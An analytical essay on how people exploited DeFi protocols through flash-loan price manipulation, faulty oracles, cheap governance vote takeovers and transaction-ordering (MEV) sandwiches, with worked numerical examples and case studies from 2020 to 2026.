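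Varma offers a different explanation for why bZx failed to recover the first trader's profit. The contracts had no way to link the trader's losing position to the winning one. In ordinary finance, a court might have ruled that both belonged to the same person and used the winning position to cover the loss. Speed alone can't explain the failure, because the profit sat for two days as collateral at another lending protocol.

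Qin and colleagues suggest two signs that separate an abusive flash loan from a legitimate one: the borrower profits from a distortion created inside the transaction, and other people lose by it. The first sign is more useful, since an ordinary arbitrageur profits from a price gap that already existed. But neither sign depends on borrowing. A millionaire who distorted a price with her own savings would show both, which is a good reason to blame the rule instead of the loan. Synthetix's rule was unsafe even without flash loans, while a lending contract that ignores prices its borrowers can move is at little risk from this kind of attack, however much they borrow. Qureshi still seems right about the number of attackers, which matters to a designer deciding how urgently to fix a rule.

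OpenZeppelin even asked whether the traders had done anything wrong. It argued that laws against market manipulation exist to stop the rich from exploiting everyone else, and that anyone with ten dollars could now manipulate a market. This overlooks bZx's lenders, who gained nothing from more people being able to take their money.

### The assumption that nobody was rich enough

Designers might have felt safe because moving the price in a large trading pool takes a lot of money. In the earlier example of a pool with 200,000 dollars and 100 coins, doubling the price takes a purchase of about 82,800 dollars. In a pool a thousand times as large, it takes about 82.8 million dollars, which very few people have to spare.

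But the buyer can recover nearly all of the money, minus the pool's fees, by selling the coins back before anyone else trades. The protection therefore came almost entirely from the difficulty of getting 82.8 million dollars for a moment, which a flash loan makes possible. OpenZeppelin called this the "now defunct no-whales assumption", a whale being a trader big enough to move a market. A contract also couldn't simply block whales who were borrowing because, as Qureshi explains, it has no reliable way to distinguish borrowed money from owned money.

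It seems reasonable for a protocol to have assumed that attacks would be expensive, since Qureshi points out that Ethereum's own security relied on the same assumption. But Ethereum's validators today have to keep their deposits locked up, so a loan that ends with the transaction can't serve as a deposit. A price or a vote count that depends only on who has money at a given instant has no such protection. OWASP's *SC04:2026 Flash Loan–Facilitated Attacks* similarly describes the exposed rules as those that rely on a user having capital at risk.

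The formal definition of reward hacking fits this case because it makes a proxy's hackability depend on which strategies are available. A collateral rule could be safe against everything its users could afford to do in 2019 and unsafe in 2020, with no change to its code, because an unrelated lending service had made new strategies possible.

In early March 2020, the biggest flash-loan pools each held a little over $20 million. By September, Aave alone offered more than $1 billion. The largest loan that Saggers and colleagues found was $2.1 billion, which an attacker borrowed in October 2021 to take $130 million from the lending protocol Cream Finance. OpenZeppelin had predicted in March 2020 that attackers would target governance votes next, and in 2022 they did so at the protocol Beanstalk.

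## How did traders make a contract act on a misleading price?

Traders gain from distorting a price only if a contract then acts on it. Lending contracts are the most exposed because they use prices to decide how much each person can borrow. *A theory of Lending Protocols in DeFi* (2025) points out that any debt the collateral doesn't cover comes out of the savers' pool.

If a lending contract prices collateral too high, a borrower can take out more than the collateral is worth and never repay. If the price is too low, the contract treats a solvent borrower as insolvent and lets liquidators buy her collateral for less than it is worth. A trader with enough capital can cause either error on purpose.

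### Where the price comes from

The simplest price source for a contract is the current price in a single trading pool. That price is always up to date, but it is safe to use only if nobody can afford to move it, even briefly, and flash loans made this affordable. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *DEFIRANGER*, searched more than 350 million Ethereum transactions for price manipulation and found 432 attacks. These belonged to nine incidents, five of them previously unknown, with total losses of about $39 million. Some of the protocols relied on a pool's live price. Others left functions open that let strangers trade with the protocol's own money, which is closer to a programming mistake.

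A lender can instead use the pool's average price over, say, the last half hour. A trader who doubles the price for one minute out of thirty raises the average by only about 3 per cent. To raise it further, she has to keep the price up while others trade against her, and a flash loan ends too soon to help.

The cost of waiting is easy to work out for the earlier pool of 200,000 dollars and 100 coins, where the 82,800 dollars needed to double the price buy about 29 coins. If the buyer can't sell them straight back, other traders will sell coins into the pool until its price returns to 2,000 dollars. Her coins are then worth about 58,600 dollars, so she has lost about 24,300 and would have to start again to keep the price up. Müller, Moumeni and Messaoudi (2026), in *Cost of Manipulation in AMM-Based Oracles*, give the general formula. For a pool with x dollars on one side, multiplying the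 price by r costs

x · (√r + 1/√r − 2).

The loss grows in proportion to the size of the pool but does not depend on how much money the lending protocol has at stake. An average is therefore a good defence for a token with deep pools but a poor one for a token that hardly anyone trades. *Vault as a credit instrument* (2026) credits Angeris and Chitra with working out in 2020 how an average's resistance to manipulation depends on market depth.

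Averages also lag, so in a crash the recorded price stays too high for a while. *Liquidation Dynamics in DeFi and the Role of Transaction Fees* (2026) warns that the resulting delay in liquidations can leave a protocol with bad debt. It proposes going back to the pool's current price and setting trading fees high enough to make manipulation unprofitable. That might work in the paper's model, but ordinary traders would pay those fees too, and some would presumably move to a cheaper pool.

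Most lenders use a third source, a feed that combines prices from several exchanges, many of them ordinary companies outside the blockchain. Xiong, Liu and Li (2026) describe the two main designs in *A Lifecycle-Oriented Detection and Defense Framework for Price Manipulation Attacks in DeFi*. At Chainlink, the largest provider, independent computers monitor the exchanges and post an update when the price has moved by more than a set amount or a set time has passed. At its rival Pyth, data providers sign prices continuously, and whoever needs a price fetches it and pays for the delivery.

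How easily a feed can be distorted also depends on how it combines its sources. Suppose three exchanges quote 2,000 dollars and one of them jumps to 20,000. The mean rises to 8,000, while the median stays at 2,000. Müller and colleagues find that whether the median is the safer choice depends on the size of the distortion. The mean is vulnerable to large distortions. But when each source is weighted by its depth, a small distortion of the mean costs more than the same distortion of the median, because shifting the median only requires moving sources with half the total weight.

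A combined feed relies on its exchanges together being deep enough that nobody can profitably move their prices, and on its operators collecting, combining and delivering those prices correctly. The first assumption failed in the Mango Markets trade.

### Mango Markets

Mango Markets was a trading and lending protocol on the Solana blockchain. Its customers could bet on the price of a token through perpetual futures, contracts that gain or lose value as the price moves and have no closing date. They could also borrow against their accounts, including gains on open bets. One of the tokens they could bet on was MNGO, Mango's own governance token. Mango valued bets on MNGO using an oracle that averaged the token's price on three exchanges.

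On 11 October 2022 a trader named Avraham Eisenberg used two accounts to take both sides of a very large position in MNGO futures, so whatever one account gained, the other would lose. He then bought MNGO on the three exchanges. The token was thinly traded, so his purchases drove up its price on all of them, which raised the oracle's average. One account now showed an enormous paper gain. Mango's contracts counted the gain as collateral, and Eisenberg used it to withdraw more than $100 million in other tokens that customers had deposited. The operation took about half an hour.

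When the buying stopped, the price fell back and the collateral lost most of its value. Eisenberg had no reason to repay the loans, although he later returned part of the money under a deal with Mango's token holders. A jury convicted him in 2024, and the trial judge set the verdict aside in 2025.

Combining prices from several exchanges didn't help Mango, and taking the median wouldn't have helped either, because all three prices had moved. A faster or more precise oracle would have reported much the same number, since the measurement was accurate and people were selling MNGO at those prices.

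Mango is therefore an awkward fit for Werner and colleagues' definition, in which an exploit opens a gap between a contract's estimate Ĝ and the true fact G. There was no gap if G is the market price, but there was a huge one if G is what the savers could get by selling the collateral. The savers needed that sale value, and the rule used the market price as a proxy for it. Müller and colleagues' model has a similar limit, because it measures manipulation against an outside price that the attacker can't affect, and a token like MNGO had no deeper market to supply one.

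The gap between price and value appears even in the small pool. A trader who buys 20 of its 100 coins pays 50,000 dollars and raises the quoted price to 3,125 dollars. A lender who multiplies 20 coins by that price records collateral of 62,500 dollars. But selling all 20 coins back would bring in at most 50,000 dollars, and they would be worth only 40,000 once other traders corrected the price. If the lender allows loans of up to 80 per cent of the recorded value, the trader can borrow 50,000 dollars and recover everything she spent. At the corrected price, the lender's collateral is worth 10,000 dollars less than the debt.

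So the price was correct for one coin and badly wrong as a value for 20. Mango's rule relied on the assumption that borrowers couldn't affect the price. That assumption was particularly expensive because a borrower could raise his own credit limit by buying MNGO. Eisenberg's futures made the problem worse because his paper gain depended on the size of his bet, while the cost of raising the price depended on how many people were willing to sell MNGO.

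Holding both sides of the trade also mattered, because a broker who knew that one person owned both accounts could have set the loss against the gain and found nothing to lend against. Varma had made the same observation about bZx two and a half years earlier.

### The same trade in 2026

Lenders have kept making this mistake. In August 2026, somebody raised the price of the MAMO token and borrowed against it at the lending protocol Moonwell. Whale Alert's *Moonwell DeFi lending protocol exploited for about $9 million* (2026) cites the security company CertiK's loss estimate of $8.7 million, and other trackers put the loss above $9 million.

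A month later, a borrower took about $3.5 million from Nostra, a lending protocol on the Starknet blockchain, using Nostra's own token as collateral. According to Rekt's *Nostra* (2026), somebody had set up a thinly funded pool with a wildly inflated price, and the oracle blended that price with a sound one when it should have rejected the discrepancy. The recorded price reached roughly 8,306 times the real one. The loan was more than six times the value of the token's entire circulating supply, which was about $550,000. Pragma, which operated the oracle, said it had warned Nostra that the feed was high-risk.

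Rekt also cites an outside estimate that the collateral was really worth $421. Dividing the $3.5 million loan by 8,306 gives almost exactly that figure, so the estimate may have been calculated from the loan. The true value could be somewhat higher, since lenders normally lend less than the full recorded value of collateral.

In the Mango case, Eisenberg moved the main markets for MNGO, whereas a sound price for Nostra's token was still available and the oracle had it. Nostra's price measurement was wrong, and a better feed would have prevented the loss.

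Attackers who use flash loans seem to be moving away from this method. *Flash loan attackers shift to logic exploits, study finds* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports on research that attributes 55 per cent of flash-loan losses to flaws in protocols' logic. Attackers had earlier concentrated on oracles. This doesn't show that price manipulation is declining overall, because a count of flash-loan attacks would leave out cases like that of the Nostra borrower, who used no flash loan.

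### Profiting from a wrong price without moving a market

A lender can stop borrowers from moving a price by fixing it in the code. Some lenders did this for wstUSR, a token built on USR. USR was supposed to stay worth one dollar, but in March 2026 an attacker broke into the system that issued it and created large amounts of it, and its market price collapsed. BingX's *DeFi's hardcoded-oracle failure strikes again* quotes Omer Goldberg, the founder of the risk management company Chaos Labs, as saying that lenders still valued wstUSR at $1.13 while it traded at about $0.63.

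Anyone could now buy the token cheaply, pledge it as collateral at the old value, borrow dollars against it and never repay. At those prices, the trade was profitable if a lender would lend more than 56 per cent of the recorded value. Fluid, one of the affected protocols, took out a short-term loan to cover all its bad debts.

The unbacked USR was created in a break-in, but the traders who followed bought a token on the open market and accepted the terms on offer, without stealing a key, moving the price or exploiting a coding error. The designers had assumed that the token's value would never change much, and the rule failed when it did. This is specification gaming by the two tests set out earlier, even though the traders had no influence on the quantity the rule used. BingX counted it as the fourth such failure in 14 months.

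Other wrong prices come from mistakes. In February 2026, Moonwell's token holders approved a change to how the protocol priced cbETH, a token that represents ether on deposit with the exchange Coinbase. One cbETH was worth about 1.12 ether. The new setup failed to multiply this ratio by the dollar price of ether, so the protocol valued a token worth about $2,200 at $1.12. According to CoinDesk's *Moonwell's $1.12 nightmare* (2026), automated liquidators seized 1,096 cbETH, worth about $2.4 million, and the protocol was left with nearly $1.8 million of bad debt. The correction had to go through a vote and a five-day timelock. According to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration*, an AI tool had written at least part of the change, though people had approved it.

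Moonwell had lost more in November 2025 because of a fault in an outside price feed, not a configuration mistake by its own staff. The Chainlink feed briefly valued one wrsETH, another token backed by ether, at about 1.65 million ether, or $5.8 billion. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell accrues almost $3.7 million of bad debt after oracle malfunction* reports that somebody was borrowing against the overvalued token within 30 seconds. The security company Halborn argues that Moonwell had followed best practice by using an outside feed that resists flash loans. A commentator quoted in Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude* thought the same attacker had profited from a different pricing discrepancy at Moonwell a month earlier and was "clearly constantly scanning" the protocol for such chances.

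Much smaller errors can be enough. In March 2026 Aave undervalued a token called wstETH by about 2.85 per cent, because two settings that should have changed together did not. Miller (2026) explains in *Aave's Oracle Incident Causes $26 Million in Liquidations* that many affected borrowers had borrowed close to their limits, so even this small error made them look insolvent. Goldberg, whose company ran the oracle, put the loss at 345 ether in a statement quoted in Rekt's *Aave*, and promised that all affected users would get their money back. The company accepted responsibility in Chaos Labs' *Post-Mortem*, the protocol's public discussion of the incident.

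Two accurate prices can give a misleading result if they are updated at different times. On 2 March 2025, liquidators closed three loans on the lending protocol Morpho and took about 14 ether of collateral. A borrower complained on Morpho's forum in a thread titled *PYTH CBETH price feed is easily manipulated, resulted in me losing $33000*. Morpho investigated with Pyth, which supplied the prices, and found no manipulation. The market compared the prices of cbETH and ether, and the updates for the two had arrived at different moments. Loans there could reach 94.5 per cent of the collateral's value, so an error of less than 3 per cent was enough to trigger liquidation for someone who had borrowed 92 per cent.

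The liquidators in the Aave and Morpho cases are hard to describe as gaming the contracts. Lending protocols pay outsiders to close risky loans quickly, and these liquidators did that job with bad information. By contrast, the November borrower at Moonwell must have known that the lender had made a mistake, because the token used as collateral was priced at $5.8 billion. But the mistake was in a number, not in the rule, so by the earlier tests this case, like the February one, counts as a programming error.

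In some price attacks, the contract acts on a misleading price only because someone broke in and forged it. In July 2026, an attacker compromised the infrastructure that supplied prices to the trading platform Ostium, made false price reports look valid and took $23.75 million, according to SC Media's *Ostium trading platform loses $23.75 million in off-chain exploit* (2026).

### Isn't this just market manipulation?

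Much of this is ordinary market manipulation. Traders have long pushed up the price of a thinly traded asset to profit from a bigger bet tied to that price, and Eisenberg's trade followed the same pattern. The US Justice Department prosecuted him for commodities fraud, market manipulation and wire fraud, and called the prosecution its "First Cryptocurrency Open-Market Manipulation Case". On this view, the blockchain is incidental, and specification gaming is just another name for market manipulation.

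Someone who has driven up a price by buying usually has to sell to make money, and selling pushes the price back down. But an automatic lending contract accepts the whole holding as collateral at the latest price, and the loan doesn't lower the price as a sale would. The borrower can then keep the loan without repaying it, so in effect the protocol has bought the collateral at the inflated price. People have also borrowed from banks against inflated shares, but a bank knows who they are and can demand more collateral or sue.

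A bank can also refuse a loan. A loan officer might ask why an obscure token's price had multiplied that day, or whether one token could be worth $5.8 billion. Mango's contracts included no such review, and because the rules were public, a trader could work out in advance how much they would pay out.

The two descriptions also differ in that a charge of manipulation concerns what the trader did and intended, while specification gaming concerns whether the rule served its purpose. Mango can be a case of both. The wstUSR trades fit only the second description, because the traders bought at the market price and the misleading price was the lenders' own fixed number. Even a well-enforced ban on manipulation would not have protected those lenders.

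## How did attackers win votes and empty treasuries?

Winning a vote can be worth far more than distorting a price to borrow too much from a lending contract, because token holders can often replace a protocol's code and spend its treasury. Since 2022, people have borrowed or bought enough votes to do both, in one case for little more than a thousand dollars.

### What a token vote counts

A governance proposal contains code and a description in plain language. Voting stays open for a fixed period, usually several days. If yes votes outnumber no votes and turnout reaches the quorum, anyone can execute the code, though in some protocols only after a timelock.

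The voting contract doesn't check that a proposal's description matches its code, so voters have to do that themselves. Most of them presumably read only the description.

Token voting relies on voters wanting the protocol to prosper, because their tokens lose value if it doesn't. This works for someone whose tokens are worth more than anything she could gain from a vote. But a holder with 1 per cent of the tokens could pass a proposal that sends her a treasury of $20 million. If the tokens together lose $20 million in value, she loses $200,000.

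*Votes as buy orders*, a proposal on Ethereum's research forum, describes the problem as a lack of individual accountability. Voters suffer collectively for a bad decision, but those who voted for it suffer no more than those who voted against it. Voters can also separate their votes from their investment, for instance by keeping the tokens while someone else takes on the price risk. The proposal would make voters back each vote with an offer to buy more tokens at 80 per cent of the current price, so that supporting a ruinous change would cost them extra.

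### Beanstalk and the borrowed majority

Beanstalk was an Ethereum protocol whose token, Bean, was supposed to stay worth one dollar. Depositors received votes in proportion to their deposits. For emergencies, the rules let a two-thirds majority put a proposal into effect after one day, without waiting for the normal voting period to end.

In April 2022, an attacker submitted a proposal whose code would hand over Beanstalk's deposits. A day later, the attacker took out flash loans of about $1 billion and deposited the money, which gave them more than two-thirds of the votes. In the same transaction, they passed the proposal under the emergency rule, collected the deposits and repaid the loans. Beanstalk lost about $182 million, according to The Block's *DeFi lending protocol Term Finance loses an estimated $8.5 million* (2026). The attacker kept roughly $76 million, and much of the rest disappeared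 when the price of Beanstalk's token, Bean, collapsed.

Under the emergency rule, a large deposit counted as evidence that the depositor cared what happened to Beanstalk, but a deposit that lasts for one transaction isn't evidence of that. The one-day wait didn't help much either, since depositors could read the proposal but couldn't see a majority forming. The attacker's votes didn't exist until the last moment.

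Many protocols now count votes by the tokens people held at an earlier point, so money borrowed for a single transaction cannot buy votes. Basis Desk's *DeFi Governance Attacks Explained* (2026) notes that attackers then have to buy tokens or borrow them for longer. Not every protocol has made this change. In June 2026 an attacker proposed, voted on and executed a change to a protocol called Token of Power within a single block, and took about $1.58 million. Bitcoinist reports that the attacker was funded with 662 ether from Tornado Cash, a service that hides where money came from, so no flash loan was needed.

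### Buying the votes

Attackers were buying votes before they started borrowing them briefly. Two months before the Beanstalk attack, an attacker bought enough tokens in Build Finance, a small organisation, to pass their own proposal and took nearly $500,000. The sums became much larger in 2026.

BonkDAO managed the treasury of BONK, a joke currency on the Solana blockchain. On 30 June 2026 somebody submitted a proposal that appeared to reward people who voted yes. Halborn found that it also contained a clause transferring 4.43 trillion BONK to the attacker. The proposal needed yes votes from about 1 per cent of all BONK, and the attacker bought that much on two exchanges for about $4.4 million. No timelock delayed the transfer, which ran on 6 July in the same transaction that closed the vote, according to QuillAudits' *BonkDAO $21.2M Governance Takeover Exploit (Explained)* (2026).

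BonkDAO put its loss at about $20 million, slightly below QuillAudits' figure, in a statement quoted in The Block's *BonkDAO loses $20 million following 'malicious governance proposal' attack* (2026). Rekt asks in *BonkDAO* how all of the organisation's roughly 18,000 members missed the proposal for six days. BonkDAO confirmed that the attackers had bought a large amount of BONK beforehand, and it gave the police details of the exchange wallets the attackers had used. But Antipov (2026) points out in *Скупили голоса — украли $20 миллионов. Хакеры обманули систему голосования в BonkDAO* that the cost of the votes is an estimate by outside analysts.

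The attacker also still owned the tokens. BONK's price fell about 7 per cent after the news, a loss of about $300,000 on a $4.4 million holding. Selling everything at once would have pushed the price down further, but the votes probably ended up costing much less than the purchase price.

By the summer of 2026, Neutron, a blockchain in the Cosmos family of connected networks, was in long-term maintenance, but two applications on it, Astroport and Drop, still held other people's money. In September, an attacker bought $20,199 worth of Neutron's governance token and passed a proposal that gave them control of both applications. Whale Alert's *Cosmos Hub resumes after 24-hour outage following attacker stake* (2026) reports that the attacker committed the tokens to the vote 12 minutes before it closed. The vote was expedited, so opponents had little time to begin with and almost none after the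 new votes appeared.

The proposal was titled "AI Agent Takeover" (Toon, 2026, *Cosmos hub halts for 24 hours after Neutron governance attack*). The contracts held about $9.5 million, but the attacker got away with only part of it because the people running Neutron and the neighbouring Cosmos Hub stopped both blockchains. *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack* (White) puts the amount taken at $1.8 million.

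The takeover of Hifi Finance in October also involved a late rush of votes. So far the public account comes from one blockchain researcher, known as Spreek, cited in EconoTimes' *Hifi Finance Vote Gave Attacker DAO Control* (2026). Spreek traced the votes to four transfers funded through Tornado Cash. Once in control, the attacker created 25 million new governance tokens, and about $1 million of users' collateral then left the protocol. Spreek's account doesn't include what the votes cost.

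### An electorate of almost nobody

The attacker at Term Labs needed to buy almost nothing to win a vote. The company ran a lending protocol, Term Finance, along with vaults that pooled deposits and lent them out. Each vault had its own DAO. Depositors had to convert their vault shares into a separate voting token to vote, and almost nobody did. Nexus Mutual's *Term Finance Governance Takeover* reports that the main ether vault had only one eligible voter, an account with a twentieth of a token.

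On 17 August 2026 an attacker deposited half an ether in that vault, converted the shares and gained 90.66 per cent of the votes. Four days later, depositing $5 in each of five dollar-denominated vaults gave the attacker all the votes in them. The attacker's proposals passed on 23 August and removed $8.47 million. The ether vault's proposal first cancelled the seven-day delay that should have applied to the rest of its actions.

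The proposal descriptions were also misleading. Term's professional vault managers often adjusted settings, and depositors could vote to block an adjustment. The notices for these adjustments told holders to "Vote YES to VETO" the change. The attacker copied that wording, but a yes vote in this case approved the attacker's code, so a depositor who followed the instructions to block the proposal would have helped it pass.

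Early accounts disagreed about whether the attacker ever had a majority. Sawinyh's *Term Finance* (2026), written a few hours after the theft, calculated that the half-ether deposit was 0.017 per cent of the vault and concluded that the system had counted a lack of objections as consent. BlockSec's *~$10.26M Lost* (2026), published three days later, traced the voting contract and found an ordinary majority vote, which the attacker won as the only voter. Sawinyh's figure and the majority are both correct, because Sawinyh compared the stake with all the deposits, while the contract compared it with only the few shares that people had converted.

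The vault's largest depositor had good reason to pay attention, but Nexus Mutual reports that it converted 2,837 shares more than an hour after the money had gone. Sawinyh counted about 2,838 shares in total, so this one account owned almost the entire vault. If it had converted its shares in time, it could have outvoted the attacker by more than 5,000 to one. Conversions by depositors that morning did save two smaller ether vaults.

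By late August, Term Labs had shut the vaults but had not published a full post-mortem, according to Rekt's *Term Labs*. OneKey's *Term Labs Says Affected Vault Fixed-Rate Lending Positions Have Been Restored* (2026) relays a later company update, which confirmed that the proposals had reduced the delay to zero and said that the core lending contracts were unaffected. OneKey's account of the update does not explain why a vote could remove a delay that was meant to restrain votes.

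### What control cost

The table compares what the votes cost with the money they controlled. It includes Moonwell, the lending protocol that lost money through wrong prices in 2025 and 2026, because somebody also tried to take it over in March 2026.

| Vote | Cost of the votes | Value controlled | Ratio | Amount taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beanstalk, April 2022 | about $900,000 in loan fees | $182m | about 200 to 1 | $76m |
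| Moonwell, March 2026 | $1,800 | $1.08m | 600 to 1 | none known |
| BonkDAO, July 2026 | $4.4m | $20m | about 5 to 1 | $20m |
| Term Labs, August 2026 | $951 | $8.5m | about 8,900 to 1 | $8.5m |
| Neutron, September 2026 | $20,199 | $9.5m | about 470 to 1 | $1.8m |
| Hifi Finance, October 2026 | unknown | about $1m | unknown | about $1m |

Some of these figures are rough. The Beanstalk cost assumes that the attacker paid Aave's 0.09 per cent fee on a billion dollars, and the $182 million is the protocol's total loss. The $951 for Term Labs comes from Whale Alert's *Term Labs governance attack drains $8.5M after attacker buys control* (2026), which repeats another outlet's report that the attacker bought governance tokens, but the more detailed accounts describe deposits instead. Half an ether was worth about $1,190 on the day of the theft, and the five small deposits in the dollar vaults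 add $25, so the ratio was probably nearer 7,000 to 1. For those five vaults alone, it was about 67,000 to 1.

An attacker has to reach the quorum and also outvote whoever objects. If Q is the quorum, N the number of votes against and p the price of a token, the cost is roughly

p · max(Q, N).

Heavy buying raises p, so the real cost is higher in a thin market. The formula doesn't include the size of the treasury. Suppose a quorum of four million tokens at $5 each protects $10 million in dollar tokens. Reaching it costs $20 million, so an attack makes little sense. If the governance token falls to 10 cents, the same quorum costs $400,000, and an attack on the $10 million could be profitable even though the rules haven't changed.

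The token's falling price probably explains much of what happened at Neutron. People had little reason to own the token of a blockchain in maintenance, but depositors still had money in the applications built on it. The voters and depositors were also partly different people, and anyone who had put money into Drop without buying Neutron's token had no say in the vote that gave Drop away.

The price of BONK, on the other hand, made almost no difference to BonkDAO's ratio, because the stolen treasury consisted of BONK. Antipov gives the currency's market value as about $400 million, so the attacker took roughly 5 per cent of all BONK by buying roughly 1 per cent. That ratio of 5 to 1 would be the same at any token price, so the quorum was too low for the treasury from the start.

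Low turnout lowers N, because when few people vote, the attacker only has to reach the quorum. DAOs with low turnout also have a good reason to set a low quorum, since with a high one they could never decide anything. Term's rules went further and set the quorum at 5 per cent of the *converted* shares, so it shrank along with the electorate. If the quorum had been 5 per cent of all the shares in the ether vault, reaching it would have cost about $350,000. That would still have bought control of nearly $7 million, but at a ratio of only about 19 to 1.

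BlockSec calls Term's two voting checks "correct implementations of majority voting". An auditor looking for coding mistakes could have passed them. Fritsch, Heimbach and colleagues found this pattern more widely when they surveyed past, theoretical and prevented attacks on DAOs. Many of the attacks exploited the human side of governance, while audits mostly concentrate on code.

Cheap votes don't guarantee success, though. At Moonwell, a security firm spotted the hostile proposal while voting was still open, and 68 per cent of the votes were against it by 26 March. In August, Binance helped stop another suspicious proposal, aimed at a treasury of $1.2 million, with less than 48 hours to spare (Faridi, 2026, *Binance Security Team Intervenes To Halt Potentially Malicious DAO Governance Proposal Threat*). Somebody was reading the proposals in both cases, whereas at Term a stranger's code was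 public for six days without being stopped.

### When the winners call it politics

In July 2024 a group of investors called the Golden Boys, led by a trader known as Humpy, won a vote at the lending protocol Compound by 682,191 votes to 633,636. Their proposal moved 499,000 of Compound's governance tokens, worth about $24 million, from the treasury into an investment product that the group had set up. Critics, including a security adviser at OpenZeppelin, called the plan a governance attack. Humpy's side denied this and presented the result as ordinary politics.

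The bloc had a reasonable case. It had tried and lost twice since May, so the idea was not a surprise. Both sides turned out in numbers well above the quorum. The product was supposed to earn a return for holders of Compound's token, who had long complained that it paid them nothing. But the group would have had a great deal of control over the money, and the decisive vote ended on a weekend. Within days the two sides made a deal in which Humpy gave up the transfer and Compound's other delegates agreed to work on a plan to share some of the protocol's income with token holders.

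A protocol's own team can also use a vote aggressively. In June 2022 Solend, a lending protocol on Solana, passed a proposal giving its team emergency powers to take over a very large borrower's account, because it feared the effects of a normal liquidation. After an outcry, a second vote the next day cancelled the first and lengthened Solend's voting period to one day. Knight and Nelson (2022) report that one wallet paid $700,000 for more voting power and ended up with 90 per cent of the votes.

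Abracadabra, a protocol that issued a dollar token called MIM, is harder to defend. In September 2026 its managers proposed closing it and paying MIM holders about four cents on the dollar. The vote failed because turnout was far below the quorum of 3 billion SPELL, the protocol's governance token. In October they tried again with a quorum of 300 million SPELL, worth $26,000.

Harrison (2026), in *Abracadabra breaks its DAO to shut down protocol*, explains that even a unanimous vote could not have met the old quorum, because only about a billion SPELL still existed. The managers also said they couldn't correct the setting on the voting website because they couldn't reach the former team members who held the keys. A quorum of 30 per cent is not low compared with BonkDAO's.

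But they announced the new quorum in the same proposal that needed it, and only two wallets voted. One belonged to the proposal's author, who cast 100 million votes. The author had bought nearly all of them with money that came mostly from a wallet labelled as the project's treasury. The other voter was that treasury wallet, which cast 296 million. Without the treasury's votes, the proposal would have missed even the reduced quorum. The voting website still shows the result as "rejected".

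According to White's *Abracadabra proposes winding down after string of hacks*, wallets that the project controlled moved about $8.3 million in July without explanation. The closure plan didn't count that money towards what MIM holders could recover.

### Takeover or unpopular vote?

In *Exploit or Just Lax Governance?*, Castro (2026) asked which of the two the BonkDAO theft had been. Checking whether someone broke a rule doesn't answer that question. The BonkDAO and Term attackers met every condition that the voting contracts imposed, while Abracadabra's managers, whom few would call hackers, declared victory in a vote that failed under the recorded quorum.

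Buying votes doesn't prove an attack either, because protocols sell governance tokens to anyone, and investors in companies also buy more shares before important decisions. How long someone intends to stay is more informative. The Beanstalk attacker was a depositor for one transaction, and the Neutron attacker committed tokens for the last 12 minutes of the vote, whereas Humpy's group campaigned for months and would have kept a large holding in Compound. But a patient attacker could pass this test by waiting.

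Deception is a strong sign of a takeover, but a hostile proposal can pass without it. BonkDAO's attacker made the transfer hard to spot, and Term's attacker gave voters misleading instructions. Neutron's attacker put "takeover" in the proposal's title, and the proposal still passed.

A more useful test is whether the proposal would have passed if everyone whose money it moved had understood it and been able to vote. Term's proposal fails this test, since its largest depositor rushed to vote against the attacker, but too late. It is hard to imagine depositors at Neutron or Beanstalk agreeing to give everything to a stranger. Compound's members, by contrast, knew what they were voting on and split almost evenly, so that vote looks like politics, although a company might have asked the self-interested party to abstain.

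A contract can't apply this test, because it can't count the votes people would have cast if they had been paying attention. People can also disagree about whose money a proposal moves. At Abracadabra, SPELL holders had the votes, but MIM holders were being offered four cents on the dollar. If MIM holders had been able to vote, the managers would have had to explain where the $8.3 million went.

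## How is money made by choosing the order of transactions?

Price attacks and vote takeovers exploit the rules of a particular protocol. Traders can also exploit a gap in the blockchain's own rules, which determine whether a transaction is valid but not which of two valid transactions goes first. Whoever fills a block can choose the order of its transactions and add their own. Researchers call the profit available from this choice maximal extractable value, or MEV.

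### A public queue with no fixed order

An Ethereum transaction normally passes from computer to computer before a validator puts it in a block. Meanwhile, it waits in the mempool, a queue of pending transactions that anyone can read. A bot can read a trade there and work out exactly how it will move a pool's price.

The rules probably leave the order to the block's maker in part because no other order is easy to enforce. Messages reach different computers at different times, so the network has no single record of who came first. The order hardly matters for plain payments. If Alice pays Bob and Carol pays Dave, the final balances are the same whichever payment goes first. *Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2019) explains that reordering such payments is generally unprofitable, but that reordering can be profitable with smart contracts such as trading pools.

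In August 2014, a year before Ethereum launched, a pseudonymous trader called pmcgoohan warned on Reddit that miners could insert their own trades before and after a customer's. Miners made Ethereum's blocks until validators replaced them in 2022. Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin replied to pmcgoohan and acknowledged the concern, according to *SoK: The Evolution of Maximal Extractable Value* (Mancino and Sevim, 2026).

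Mancino and Sevim also give a formal definition. Let s₀ be the state of the blockchain before the block, A the set of available transactions, and Σ(A) every possible ordering of every selection from A. Then

MEV(s₀, A) = max profit(s₀, σ), taken over all σ in Σ(A).

For this to cover the trades pmcgoohan described, A has to include transactions that the block's maker could add. Nobody can be sure they have found the maximum, because someone may think of a better strategy. Most studies therefore measure what people actually took.

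### Arbitrage, liquidation and the sandwich

Profits from arbitrage and liquidation go to whoever reacts first. In the earlier pool of 200,000 dollars and 100 coins, a purchase of 20 coins raised the quoted price from 2,000 to 3,125 dollars. The next trader can buy 20 coins elsewhere for 40,000 dollars and sell them to the pool for 50,000. Only one trader can collect that 10,000 dollars, so having the transaction right after the purchase is worth almost that much. Liquidators race in the same way, because only the first to close an unsafe loan gets the discounted collateral.

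In a sandwich, the trader also has to trade before somebody else. Suppose a user sends 10,000 dollars to the same pool at its original price. Without interference, she would receive 4.76 coins. A bot detects her waiting transaction and buys first, also spending 10,000 dollars. Her purchase then goes through at a higher price, and she receives only 4.33 coins. The bot immediately sells its coins back for about 10,950 dollars, a profit of about 950 dollars before fees. The user ends up with 0.43 fewer coins, worth about 870 dollars on the open market.

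Users can limit the damage by setting a minimum number of coins they will accept. If she had insisted on 99 per cent of the expected amount, her trade would have failed. A smaller sandwich could still have cost her up to 95 dollars. But a very strict minimum also makes trades fail when the price moves for ordinary reasons.

*The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Re-Ordering* (2025) describes a sandwich attack from 10 May 2025. A user spent 0.83 ether on a token called RATO and received about 157 million tokens instead of 167 million, a loss of nearly 6 per cent. The attacking bot took in about $128.

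### How much people have made

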